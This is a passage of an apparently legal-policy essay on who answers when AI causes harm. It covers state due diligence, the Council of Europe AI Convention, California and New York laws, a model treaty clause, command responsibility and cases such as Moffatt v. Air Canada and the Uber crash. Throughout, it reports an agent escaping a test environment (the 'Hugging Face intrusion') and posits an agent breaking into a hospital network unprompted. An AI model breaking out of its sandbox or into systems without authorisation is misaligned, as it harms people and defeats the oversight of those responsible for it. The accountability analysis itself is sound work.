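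The duty is the most uncertain part of the claim. B would argue that due diligence is a general rule that covers serious harm to people abroad, whatever the technology. If A is the United States, it would probably reply that no such rule binds states in cyberspace. The rest of the analysis assumes that B wins this argument.

Foreseeability is easier to show. As in the human rights claim, A would struggle to call an unprompted break-in speculative after the Hugging Face intrusion, although nobody could have known which agent would break in next or when. Such an intrusion could obviously kill people if it hit a hospital.

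Foreseeability alone does not establish a breach, because A only had to take reasonable measures. The answer therefore changes with what A knew and what it had done:

| Situation in country A | Was the harm foreseeable? | Did A breach its duty? |
|---|---|---|
| It enforced rules on testing and monitoring, and had no warnings about this agent | In general terms | Probably not |
| It had rules, but its regulator ignored incident reports about this agent | Yes, specifically | Very likely |
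| It had no AI law and received no reports | In general terms | Probably, unless other laws were adequate |
| It had no AI law and ignored incident reports | Yes, specifically | Almost certainly |

Suppose the company had reported two earlier break-ins by the same agent, and A's regulator had filed the reports without reading them. A would have had rules but not the "level of vigilance in their enforcement" that *Pulp Mills* requires. A government with a well-designed reporting system is therefore exposed to more responsibility if it does not act on what it learns. To prove this failure, B would still need to obtain the reports, which may be confidential.

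A government should not be able to avoid this by having no reporting system, because due diligence includes a duty to find out about risks. But a state that has no AI law is not automatically in breach. As in the human rights claim, A could point to its ordinary laws, since international law lets A choose its means. B would have to show that those laws left a serious risk uncontrolled.

Switzerland once accepted responsibility for this kind of failure. In 1986 a fire at a Sandoz chemical warehouse near Basel sent toxic chemicals into the Rhine. According to the International Law Commission, the Swiss government acknowledged that it had not exercised due diligence to prevent the accident through adequate regulation of the industry. The admission helps B, but it is unusual, and governments that expect a large claim have good reason not to make one.

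B may not receive compensation because it may be unable to prove causation. The Court requires a "sufficiently direct and certain" link between the wrongful act and the injury. The wrongful act here is poor regulation, so B must show that better regulation would have prevented the deaths. In 2007 the Court held that Serbia had failed to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica but awarded no compensation for that failure, because the evidence did not show that Serbia could have averted the genocide by doing its duty.

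If A ignored reports about this agent, the causal link is fairly strong, because A could have ordered the company to withdraw it. If A had no AI law, B has to specify the law A should have passed and show that it would have caught this agent. The lack of a law makes a breach easier to prove but can make causation harder to prove. The hospital's weak security would not defeat the claim by itself, since an injury can have several causes, but it might reduce the award.

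If B proves all this, A must make full reparation. Nobody can restore the patients' lives, so this would mainly mean compensation, which A would pay to B and not directly to the families. A must also end any continuing breach, even if B cannot prove damage. That could mean passing a law or enforcing the one it has.

B might struggle to collect compensation from A. Neither the United States nor China accepts the Court's general jurisdiction, so B might have to rely on negotiation or on countermeasures, such as suspending some of its own obligations towards A. Nayak and colleagues examined eleven cyber operations that investigators had linked to states, and found almost no legal consequences or compensation. One was NotPetya, malware that in 2017 caused an estimated $10 billion in damage across 65 countries. The researchers chose the cases to illustrate a gap, so their findings do not show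 how often states pay. But claims over these operations should have been easier than B's, because the states themselves were the suspected attackers.

If A took reasonable care, B receives nothing from A, however many patients died. The seabed chamber wanted a trust fund to fill this gap. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) looks for a similar solution for AI, drawing on compensation and insurance schemes for nuclear accidents and vaccine injuries. A fund could pay the families without anyone proving that A was careless, but payment by itself would not hold anyone responsible.

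### A state that answers, without a named human

If B wins, the judgment will name A but need not name a minister, a regulator or anyone at the company, because the articles cover only states and leave individual responsibility to other law. Such a judgment satisfies the responsibility principle only if an institution can count as the responsible human. A could also meet its duty with a law that fines companies without identifying a responsible person.

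An older part of due diligence does require states to pursue individuals. In 1923 gunmen in Greece killed the Italian general Enrico Tellini and members of his commission, which was marking the Greek-Albanian border. Jurists consulted by the League of Nations concluded that a state is responsible for a political crime against foreigners on its territory if it fails to take reasonable measures to prevent the crime or to pursue, arrest and bring to justice the criminal. But the duty to pursue a criminal presupposes a human one, and there is none in the hospital example.

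B would also probably act too late to protect its patients. In principle, it could complain as soon as there was a serious risk, just as Argentina won its claim about notification without proving pollution. But Argentina had a treaty that entitled it to see Uruguay's plans and to go to the Court. B has no such treaty with A on AI, and would probably learn about the agent only when the hospital stopped working.

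## A new instrument: what states have written and what has been proposed

Country B's claim would be easier if A and B both belonged to a treaty on civilian AI. States have written one such treaty, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU, and includes the European Court of Human Rights. Eleven non-member states joined the negotiations, including the United States, Japan and Canada, but China did not. The treaty opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024.

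Article 9 of the Council of Europe's AI convention (2024) comes closest to the responsibility principle. It requires each party to "adopt or maintain measures to ensure accountability and responsibility" for the adverse impacts of AI on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Unlike the CCW, it is not limited to weapons or armed conflict.

But it does not mention humans. The Council of Europe's (2024) explanatory report, which is an aid to understanding and not an authoritative interpretation, describes those who must answer as "individuals, organisations, or entities", and asks that people be able to trace decisions back to "specific individuals or entities". Because of the "or", a state whose law makes only companies liable would comply. The weapons negotiators, by contrast, required individual accountability and left out companies.

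The duty is also light, because "adopt or maintain" means that a party may rely on laws it already has. According to the explanatory report, no provision is intended to create new human rights obligations. A government that believes its negligence law already covers AI could ratify the treaty without changing any laws.

The life-cycle part of the principle is better covered. The explanatory report lists eight stages, from planning and design to retirement, and covers them "no matter which actor is involved". Research and development on systems not yet made available for use is exempt, unless the testing could interfere with human rights. This exception could matter a great deal, because the agent in the Hugging Face intrusion escaped from a test environment. A developer might argue that a test it meant to isolate could not have interfered with human rights, though that is hard to argue after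 July 2026. Once a developer releases a system, its earlier design and development should in principle comply too, so the exception mostly postpones scrutiny.

The treaty does not cover "matters relating to national defence", a phrase the drafters took from the organisation's Statute. Parties also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It does cover ordinary law enforcement, and dual-use systems whose intended use is unrelated to national security. A police drone that selects its own targets, which worried Heyns and Chengeta, could therefore fall under this treaty even though the CCW does not cover it.

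### Companies under the Convention

Article 3 sets different rules for public authorities and companies. A party must apply the treaty to its public authorities and to private contractors acting for them. For all other companies, it must "address risks and impacts" in a manner that fits the treaty's purpose. It must declare whether it will do this by applying the treaty's main chapters to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". According to the explanatory report, these measures may be voluntary.

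The Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, PACE, had always held that the treaty should cover private actors. CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* reports that the assembly called on member states to recognise, when they ratify, that the treaty applies fully to private actors. The Dutch government's treaty database lists three declarations on the subject in its entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Overheid.nl). Norway will apply the treaty's main chapters to companies. The EU will do so through its AI Act, for companies that sell or use AI in the EU. Ukraine chose to take other measures instead of applying those chapters to companies.

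In the hospital example, much would therefore depend on A's declaration. Even if A had chosen full application, the article on remedies might do little for the families, since it requires remedies only "to the extent remedies are required by" a party's existing international obligations. If A owes nothing to patients abroad under human rights law, the article does not change that. Article 9's text has no such limit, but the explanatory report also ties "adverse impacts" principally to existing obligations.

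B could not take A to court under the treaty either. Parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. Each party must set up an independent domestic body to oversee compliance, and must report to a conference of the parties within two years and periodically after that. These arrangements are reasonable for a framework treaty, but a government that ignores them risks little beyond embarrassment.

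### Signatures, ratification and status

None of this binds anyone as treaty law yet. As of 23 October 2026, the Overheid.nl table listed 21 signatories and only one ratification, by the EU. The Council of Europe (2026) announced the EU's ratification on 15 May. The United States and Britain signed on the first day but had not ratified. No EU member state had signed separately.

The treaty is not in force in December 2026. To enter into force, it needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and then a wait of at least three months. The EU is not a member, so its ratification does not count towards the three. Even if four more signatories had ratified the day after that table's date, the treaty could not have entered into force before February 2027.

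Switzerland shows why ratification is slow even for a willing government. Its cabinet decided in February 2025 to ratify, and the country signed that March. Before ratifying, it wants a law on transparency, data protection, non-discrimination, supervision and risk assessment. Swiss OFCOM's *Artificial intelligence* lists the public consultation on the draft for spring 2027.

### Red lines

Campaigners have instead proposed international "red lines" that AI must not cross. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which The Future Society and others launched around the UN General Assembly in September 2025, urged governments to agree on these limits, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. It called for all companies that provide advanced AI to be accountable to shared thresholds, but did not ask for a responsible individual. In early December 2026 there was no sign that governments would meet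 the deadline.

The closed London session of December 2025, part of a conference called the Athens Roundtable, went into more detail. Several of the red lines that participants discussed require a human:

- For critical infrastructure, AI may recommend actions but "never execute them without human intervention".
- For weapons, a human must explicitly confirm any lethal engagement.
- For courts, no AI may decide criminal sanctions, and AI-influenced decisions need human review and a way to challenge them.

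These rules are mostly about control, and only the passage on weapons connects control to responsibility. According to that passage, human control is essential because the most advanced systems are so inscrutable that victims generally cannot contest a decision or hold a human accountable for it. The concern is right, but the remedy does not quite follow, because someone who confirms an inscrutable recommendation understands it no better than the victim does. Confirmation provides a person to blame, which is useful only if that person had a real basis for refusing. The participants saw part of this problem, noting that it is difficult to verify that a human overseer is not merely rubber-stamping.

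A ban on an AI behaviour does not settle who must answer when the ban is broken. If a treaty banned agents from breaking into networks without authorisation, everyone could agree that the agent that disabled the hospital had done something forbidden, but the ban alone would not determine whether the developer, the company running the agent or the employee who set its permissions had to answer. Some of the Athens wording makes this harder because it puts the duty on the machine. For instance, it says AI systems "should be strictly forbidden" from giving instructions for chemical or biological weapons. Moyes criticised opponents of autonomous weapons for the same slip. The Athens participants presumably meant developers, but treaty drafters would have to say so.

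A rule on who is responsible for an agent does not ban anything, so a company could run a very dangerous agent as long as it had named someone. That might be tolerable for an agent that books flights, but not for one that could bring down power grids in several countries, because no individual could compensate for the damage. For agents that dangerous, a ban matters more than a rule on responsibility, though there must still be someone to enforce it against.

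The Convention requires each party to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, but lets the party decide whether to impose one.

### What the UN dialogue and the White House accord added

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with its first session planned for July 2026 in Geneva. The resolution limits the Dialogue to non-military uses and lists accountability and human oversight among its subjects. This scope makes it the natural UN forum for a civilian version of the principle. But the General Assembly designed it to end in a summary by its co-chairs, without a negotiated text, so states can raise and support the principle there without taking on any obligation.

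The White House accord of 29 September 2026 involves companies more directly. It is a set of voluntary commitments signed with President Trump, according to *What's In A Name?* by the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026). Reuters (2026) reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later.

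After an accident, auditors could help establish who decided what, which would make a responsibility rule easier to enforce. But the announced steps do not make anyone on a safety team answerable to the victims or to a foreign government, and a voluntary commitment gives B no legal claim.

### What California and New York require

Two American states already impose binding duties on developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies most of its duties to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and protect employees who raise concerns. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

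Developers must report, among other incidents, any loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury. If the company in the hospital example had developed the model itself and came under California law, it would have to report the deaths. If there were an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it would have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. This resembles the duty to warn in *Corfu Channel*, except that the company warns an authority, which may be far from the hospital. If the company had only built its agent on someone else's model, it would probably not have to report the deaths.

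SB 53 also has an unusual definition of catastrophic risk, which includes a model acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it. For these acts, which have no human perpetrator, the legislators gave the company a duty to plan and report. The harm must also reach a high threshold, more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or $1 billion in damage, which harm at a single hospital might not meet.

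New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is broadly similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million after that. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also required a developer's safety protocol to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance. This is the closest either state came to naming a human. Even so, an executive responsible for compliance need not answer for what an agent does when the company has followed its protocol.

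Both laws mainly require information, which makes it easier to find out what went wrong. They leave ordinary courts to decide who is responsible.

### A model clause

An instrument that moved the principle to civilian frontier AI would have to go further. The following sentence is an illustration, and no state has proposed it:

> Each Party shall require by law, backed by penalties, that any organisation training or operating frontier AI within its jurisdiction name in advance a person who has the power to stop the system. The law shall hold that person and the organisation together answerable for decisions to train, release and run the system until it is retired.

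**Who bears the duty.** The clause binds states, which must then bind organisations and people through national law, just as the Chemical Weapons Convention requires states to enact criminal penalties. A treaty could try to bind companies directly, but there would be no international court to hear the cases. Binding states also gives B an undisputed primary rule, which it lacked under the law of state responsibility. If A passed no such law, A would be in breach, and B would not have to prove what a careful government would have done.

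The clause covers operators as well as developers because the company in the hospital example may be only a customer. The developer's named person would answer for training and releasing the model, and the operator's for running the agent. If a developer lets anyone download a model, it can no longer stop the copies, so its named person answers for the decision to release and the operators answer for the rest. The two companies might still blame each other and leave no one responsible, which is the outcome Moyes feared. Naming people in advance makes this less likely, but a court might still have to divide the responsibility between them.

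**Which decisions count.** In the hospital example, nobody decided to use a weapon, and the agent's choice to break in was not a human decision. A drafter could limit the clause to decisions that someone knew might cause serious harm, but that would excuse a company for not thinking about the risk. The December 2025 redraft covers decisions "with regard to" a system, which is too broad when no weapon is involved because it could include the work of almost anyone in the company.

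The illustration therefore covers three types of decision that somebody always makes, whatever they foresee. Someone decided to run the agent and gave it access to the internet. What that person knew or should have known would affect the penalty. The clause's weakest word is "answerable", which it does not define. At a minimum, it should mean explaining the decision to a regulator and facing a sanction for failing to take reasonable care. States would probably disagree about anything stricter, such as punishment without fault.

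The clause does not let a company stand in for a responsible human, but it keeps the company liable too. There is a reasonable case for holding only the company liable, because companies have the money to compensate families, and many decisions about AI are collective, so singling out one employee may be unfair. In *Calvelli*, the European Court accepted a civil remedy for ordinary negligence. The case for also holding a person responsible is mostly about incentives. For a company large enough to come under SB 53's main duties, the maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2% of annual revenue, so an executive may treat it as a cost of doing business. They would probably read a test report more carefully if the law named them as responsible for the release.

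A company could, however, name a junior employee to take the blame, or a senior one who has no practical means of intervening. The clause therefore requires that the named person have the power to stop the system. It may also have to forbid companies from reimbursing personal fines, since otherwise the company would end up paying them.

The duty starts before training, because a model can do damage before its release, as the July intrusion showed. The Convention's exception for research would leave part of this period uncovered. California offers a better precedent, since large developers there must also manage the risks of models that they use only internally. The drawback of starting this early is that universities and small companies would need to know whether their work counts as frontier AI. A threshold based on computing operations is easy to check, but the Athens participants pointed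 out that developers may reach the same capabilities with less computing power as methods improve. States would have to update the threshold regularly, preferably without amending the treaty each time.

**How to detect and punish a breach.** The easiest breach to detect is a failure to name someone. A regulator could keep a register and, before anyone was hurt, penalise any developer or operator that had not filed an entry. It is harder to check whether the named person can stop the system. Surprise drills, in which the regulator orders a halt and times it, might help. Incident reports, outside audits and protected whistleblowers would supply evidence about the decisions themselves. The clause fails if A's regulator does not check for breaches, though B could still point to an obligation more specific than due diligence.

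### Three vehicles

States could put such a clause in a separate treaty, in a protocol to an existing treaty or in national laws based on an agreed text.

| Vehicle | Main advantage | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Separate treaty | States can choose the scope and the conditions for joining | The United States or China may stay out |
| Protocol to the Council of Europe Convention | A framework and a forum already exist on paper | The Convention is not in force, and China is outside it |
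| National laws on an agreed text | They can take effect quickly and bind companies directly | They give a foreign state no claim |

A separate treaty is the cleanest option legally. Supporters could negotiate it outside any consensus body, as supporters of the mine ban did, but the major powers might again stay out. Their absence would be more damaging than it was for the mine ban, because frontier AI development is concentrated in two countries. Still, a treaty among countries that buy AI could impose conditions on companies in countries that never joined, because developers want foreign customers. The EU's declaration under the Convention, for example, covers any company that puts AI on the EU market, wherever it is based.

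The CCW is poorly suited to a protocol on civilian AI because it deals with weapons, and in November 2026 its parties agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus. The Council of Europe Convention fits the subject much better, and its preamble allows for "further instruments" on specific issues. A protocol that bound only the states that joined it would be easier to adopt than an amendment, which every party must accept. But a state that signed the Convention because it could choose voluntary measures for companies is unlikely to accept a protocol that removes that choice. China could join the Convention only after it enters into force, and only if invited with the consent of every party.

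The Athens participants preferred the third vehicle. According to The Future Society, they broadly agreed that incremental harmonisation was more practical than waiting for an ambitious treaty, and they saw model laws, which each country adapts for itself, as a promising method. They mentioned UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law commission, as a possible drafter. Its 2024 model law on automated contracting attributes what an automated system does to the person who uses it for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. A "person" in that law can be a company, so the drafters took the looser reading of "human", but they agreed on a rule that attributes no actions to the machine itself.

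SB 53 took effect about three months after California's governor signed it, and New York then amended its own law to bring it closer to California's. This is only one pair of states, but it suggests that a legal text can spread without a treaty. But a country that wants to attract developers can decline to copy the law, which is the problem the seabed chamber saw with "sponsors of convenience". It can also copy the law and later repeal it. In the United States, Congress could also override the state laws.

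National laws are probably the best place to start, because drafters could test whether naming a person changes how companies behave before trying to persuade a hundred governments. The claim between A and B would still require a treaty.

### Is a new instrument worth the trouble?

The best reason for a new instrument is that the existing routes rarely hold an individual accountable. A new instrument could also cover harm that does not threaten life, and it could require action before an accident without B having to identify a victim.

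The most obvious objection is delay. A Council of Europe committee set out possible elements of the AI treaty in December 2021. Governments adopted the text in May 2024, which is quick for a treaty, but it still had only one ratification more than two years later. AI developers release several generations of models in that time, so a clause that regulates particular capabilities could be out of date before it binds anyone. A clause about who is responsible for decisions should stay relevant longer, since somebody will still decide to release a model in 2030, unless companies hand that decision to AI, which would make the clause more necessary and harder to apply.

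The risk of weak wording is a more serious objection, because the states whose companies build frontier AI have the most reason to ask for it. CAIDP reports that even the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly found the Convention's provisions general and abstract, a result of accommodating different legal and political traditions. A negotiator could remove most of the model clause's effect by replacing "a person" with "a person or entity", and could weaken it further by adding "as appropriate" after "penalties". A weak treaty might be worse than none if governments cited it as proof that they had dealt with the problem.

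The objection about duplication is partly right. Most countries already have laws on negligence, product safety and cybercrime, and the EU has its AI Act. If the aim is to compensate the hospital families, another treaty may only add paperwork, and improving access to the courts in country A would help them more. But those laws generally assign responsibility after the harm, when it may be impossible to identify a responsible person. A duty to name someone beforehand would not duplicate them. It would also let B complain to A about a missing law before B's hospital was harmed.

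## What the principle relies on in war, and the nearest civilian counterparts

Naming a responsible person in advance, as the model clause would require, achieves little unless other rules attach consequences to being named. In war, those rules already exist. Subordinates must obey officers' orders, courts can convict superiors who let subordinates commit crimes, and states review weapons before fielding them. The CCW parties could state the responsibility principle in one sentence because they could rely on these rules. Civilian law has a rough counterpart to each of them.

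| In war | Nearest civilian counterpart | What the counterpart lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of command | Company management | Authority over everyone who builds and runs the system |
| Command responsibility | Liability of directors and officers | A general crime of failing to control what one supervises |
| War crimes courts | Negligence and product liability claims | Punishment, and usually a named individual |
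| Legal review of new weapons | Risk assessment before release | A legal test that the product must pass |

### Commanders and managers

Commanders must make sure their troops know humanitarian law, prevent them from breaking it and, where necessary, punish those who do. *Duty of commanders*, in the Guide to Humanitarian Law, applies these duties to anyone who commands in practice, including the leaders of armed groups.

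The US Navy expects even more of its captains. In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler describes a captain who is asleep in her cabin when negligence causes her ship to collide. The Navy relieves her of command anyway, because she should have built a crew that acts responsibly without her. By the same reasoning, Filler argues that a commander who authorises an autonomous system to attack certain targets within set limits has delegated carrying out the attack but remains responsible for it.

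A company has ranks too, but its managers' authority comes from contracts and doesn't extend beyond the company. In the hospital example, one firm may have trained the model, another built the agent and a third deployed it, and no manager can give orders to all three. Some managers may not know that the agent exists. Blycha and colleagues believe that people in most organisations already use AI agents without approval, often without the directors' knowledge. They argue that directors ought to know about such use, so ignorance should not protect them. This rule is a reasonable way to make companies look for unapproved agents, but it also makes directors answer for agents they never had a chance to command.

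### Command responsibility

Under command responsibility, a commander who fails in the duty to control subordinates can be criminally liable. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, applies when people under a superior's effective authority commit crimes because the superior failed to control them. A military commander must have known of the crimes or "should have known" (Public.Law, *Rome Statute*). The test is more lenient for other superiors, who must have known or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" the crimes (University of Nottingham, *Superior / subordinate relationship (military)*). In both cases, the superior must also have failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or report the crimes.

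The second test can apply to company managers. In 2000 the UN tribunal for Rwanda, whose statute had a similar rule, convicted Alfred Musema, a tea factory director, partly for attacks that factory employees carried out during the genocide.

But command responsibility depends on someone else's crime, so it is a poor fit for machines. *The Doctrine of Superior/Command Responsibility*, from the Peace and Justice Initiative, describes a relationship between a superior and "the perpetrators", and a machine cannot be a perpetrator because it has no guilty state of mind. If soldiers deliberately misuse an autonomous weapon, their commander may be liable under Article 28. If the weapon kills civilians and nobody intended it, there may be no crime for the commander to have prevented. A prosecutor would then have to show that the commander was directly guilty, for example by launching the weapon knowing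 that it would hit civilians.

National law is also uneven. States have a duty to make a commander's failure to act punishable, according to the ICRC's *Command Responsibility and Failure to Act*. The Case Matrix Network, which supports national prosecutions of international crimes, counted at least 16 states that had implemented all or many of Article 28's requirements for military commanders, and at least 50 others that had some provisions on the subject. The Court had 123 member states at the time.

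The usual civilian counterpart is the duty of care that directors owe their company. Blycha and colleagues cite *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), which arose after contaminated ice cream killed three people. The Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors because the board allegedly had no system for monitoring food safety. Directors of an AI developer could face a similar suit if the board never hears about escaped agents. But the claim belongs to the company, so any damages go to the company rather than to the victims.

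American food law comes much closer to command responsibility. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rats in its Baltimore warehouse, the company received a warning, and a second inspection found that the problem remained. Park said he had left the matter to dependable subordinates. In 1975 the US Supreme Court upheld his conviction without requiring proof that he had taken part in the violation or intended it. His position gave him the power to prevent the violation, and that was enough, although an executive could still argue that he had been powerless to prevent it.

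*United States v. Park* shows that a peacetime court can convict an executive for a failure nobody intended, which would be hard to do under Article 28. But the fine was only $250, and the doctrine applies under particular statutes, mainly on food, drugs and the environment. A legislature would have to write a new statute to cover AI agents.

### War crimes courts and civil claims

The International Criminal Court tries only human beings, never states or companies. The 1949 Geneva Conventions also oblige every party to search for people suspected of the worst war crimes, whatever their nationality, and try them or hand them over. In principle, then, a commander should not be able to escape trial by moving abroad. No comparable system covers a manager in country A whose negligence kills patients in country B. Prosecutors in B could bring charges, but they would probably need A to extradite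 the manager.

War crimes law is much less useful after an accident, because most war crimes require intent or knowledge. Civilians harmed in a lawful attack generally have no right to compensation. Under negligence law, a defendant can be liable without intent or knowledge, for failing to take reasonable care. Product liability can go further and make a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defective product without proof of carelessness. A 2024 EU directive expressly extends this liability to software, for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts assessing a defect must consider a product's ability to keep learning after its release, as Blycha and colleagues note.

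Victims of accidental harm are therefore better off in peacetime than in war. They have a realistic claim for compensation, though they lose the fairly remote prospect of seeing someone put on trial.

### Weapons review and release decisions

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires each party to review any new weapon it studies, develops, acquires or adopts. According to the text in the ICRC's *Article 36 of Additional Protocol I*, the state must determine whether using the weapon would "in some or all circumstances" violate the Protocol or any other international law that binds it. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, describes this as one of the few rules of humanitarian law that apply in peacetime as well as war. A defence ministry has to review targeting software it buys in peacetime, even if a private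 company wrote it.

Some states outside the Protocol also review their weapons, as the ICRC's *Legal Review of New Weapons* notes. The United States is the best-known example. But the treaty leaves the procedure to each state and does not require states to publish the results. The ICRC's *Review of new weapons*, written in 2006 or later, mentions only a few countries with formal review mechanisms. Supporters of a civilian version therefore cannot assume that the military one works well.

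Frontier developers also test their models before release, and California already requires the largest to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. But a weapons reviewer assesses whether the law would forbid a weapon's use, and can consult a large body of rules on targeting and unnecessary suffering. Developers estimate how likely their models are to cause serious harm, and largely decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. If a review finds that every use of a weapon would be unlawful, the state may not use it, whereas a developer with a worrying test result often has to make a commercial judgement.

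Even a faithful copy of Article 36 might have cleared the hospital agent, because its task was lawful. To catch the problem, reviewers would have to ask what the agent might do outside that task. Under the standard Filler would set, nobody may lawfully use a weapon whose behaviour people cannot reliably understand in the setting where it operates. If legislators applied that standard to commercial agents, developers would probably have to withdraw many of them.

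### The accountability gap in war

Many scholars doubt that these arrangements secure responsibility even on the battlefield. In the classic argument, published in 2007, the philosopher Robert Sparrow asked who could be held responsible if a weapon that learns did something that would otherwise be a war crime. He ruled out the programmers because they cannot foresee everything the weapon will do, the commander because commanders cannot control its choices, and the machine because it cannot suffer punishment in any meaningful sense. Since that left nobody to hold responsible, Sparrow concluded that using such a weapon would be wrong.

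S. Kate Devitt's *Meaningful human command* explains why holding the commander responsible is a problem. To be morally responsible, people need enough knowledge and freedom to decide, and the ability to foresee the consequences reasonably well. An operator may not meet these conditions when a swarm contains too many machines, a cyber defence reacts too fast, or a submarine drone is so slow that nobody can stay attentive. The chapter cites earlier warnings by Peter Asaro and Noel Sharkey that people lose control of decisions made at machine speed.

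Devitt borrows the remedy from medicine, where patients can write instructions for when they can no longer decide. Commanders would write an "advance control directive" before a military operation. They would first watch the system in simulation, with fast decisions slowed to a human pace and slow ones sped up. Devitt leaves open whether autonomous systems will behave predictably enough for this to work.

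Filler denies that the technology creates a gap, arguing that human decisions in combat have always been opaque and that software at least keeps a log. On this view, any gap results from an institution's deliberate or negligent choice, and the main danger is that leaders will use the machine as "moral insulation". Filler also warns that a log is only evidence, and that somebody still has to answer for what it records.

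These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different sanctions. The Navy can relieve a captain without proving what she knew, but a criminal court cannot imprison her without that proof. Filler shows that a military institution can always hold somebody answerable, but Sparrow's worry still applies to serious punishment, which people deserve only if they are at fault.

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) holds that human commanders must judge whether an attack is lawful and remain accountable for that judgement, because a human always makes the decision to launch. It sets aside whether anyone can hold users to account in practice. A human also started the agent in the hospital example, but the law closely regulates the decision to launch an attack, whereas starting an office agent is an everyday act subject to hardly any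 rules.

### An airline's chatbot

The responsibility principle's first part, that a machine cannot be held accountable, came up in a dispute over an airline refund. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that customers could apply up to 90 days after the ticket was issued, even if they had already travelled. Under the policy on another page of the website, customers could not claim after travelling, and Air Canada refused the refund.

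In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. Moffatt won $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

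The small-claims tribunal clearly rejected the idea that a company can shift responsibility to its software, though other courts do not have to follow its decision. It held only the company responsible. The decision does not identify anyone who wrote, configured or checked the chatbot, and Moffatt did not need to.

Suppliers may also be held responsible. Blycha and colleagues cite *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a job applicant alleged that screening software supplied by the company Workday discriminated against him. In July 2024 a federal court in California let him pursue the claim that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, in the ordinary legal sense of someone who acts for another.

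### The driver in the Uber car

By contrast, prosecutors did pursue an individual after the first death involving an autonomous test vehicle. On 18 March 2018, an Uber car under computer control hit Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had designed it not to brake in an emergency and relied on the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, to intervene. Vasquez was looking down until about a second before the crash.

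The investigators named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause. They also found that Uber had assessed risks inadequately, supervised its operators badly and done too little about complacency, and that Arizona had not overseen the testing properly.

Only one of these failures led to a prosecution. A prosecutor concluded that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber (Wamsley, *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*). Vasquez faced a charge of negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that Uber shared the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee (NHPR, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, 2023). Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks of the crash.

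The outcome formally satisfies even the strict reading of the responsibility principle, since an individual human answered in a criminal court. It is still an uncomfortable precedent because, although Vasquez had neglected her one task, other people had decided to switch off the emergency braking and rely on her. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", a person who absorbs the blame for a system they had limited control over. A rule that requires a responsible human without specifying how senior that person must be could easily produce more such cases.

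### Tesla's share of the blame

The *Benavides v. Tesla* verdict divided responsibility between a driver and a manufacturer. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He bent down to look for a dropped phone, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. It hit a parked vehicle and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo.

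In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible. Insurance Journal (2026) reports compensatory damages of $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages for the two to share. McGee had already settled with both. Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame and that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, finding that the evidence more than supported it.

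Tesla appealed, and the appeal was pending in summer 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), which objects to a duty to install safety features that are not standard in the industry. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) and a coalition led by the Chamber filed briefs supporting Tesla in July. Florida's attorney general, joined by Alabama's and Georgia's, asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. On Tesla's $42.6 million in compensatory damages, that limit would be about $128 million.

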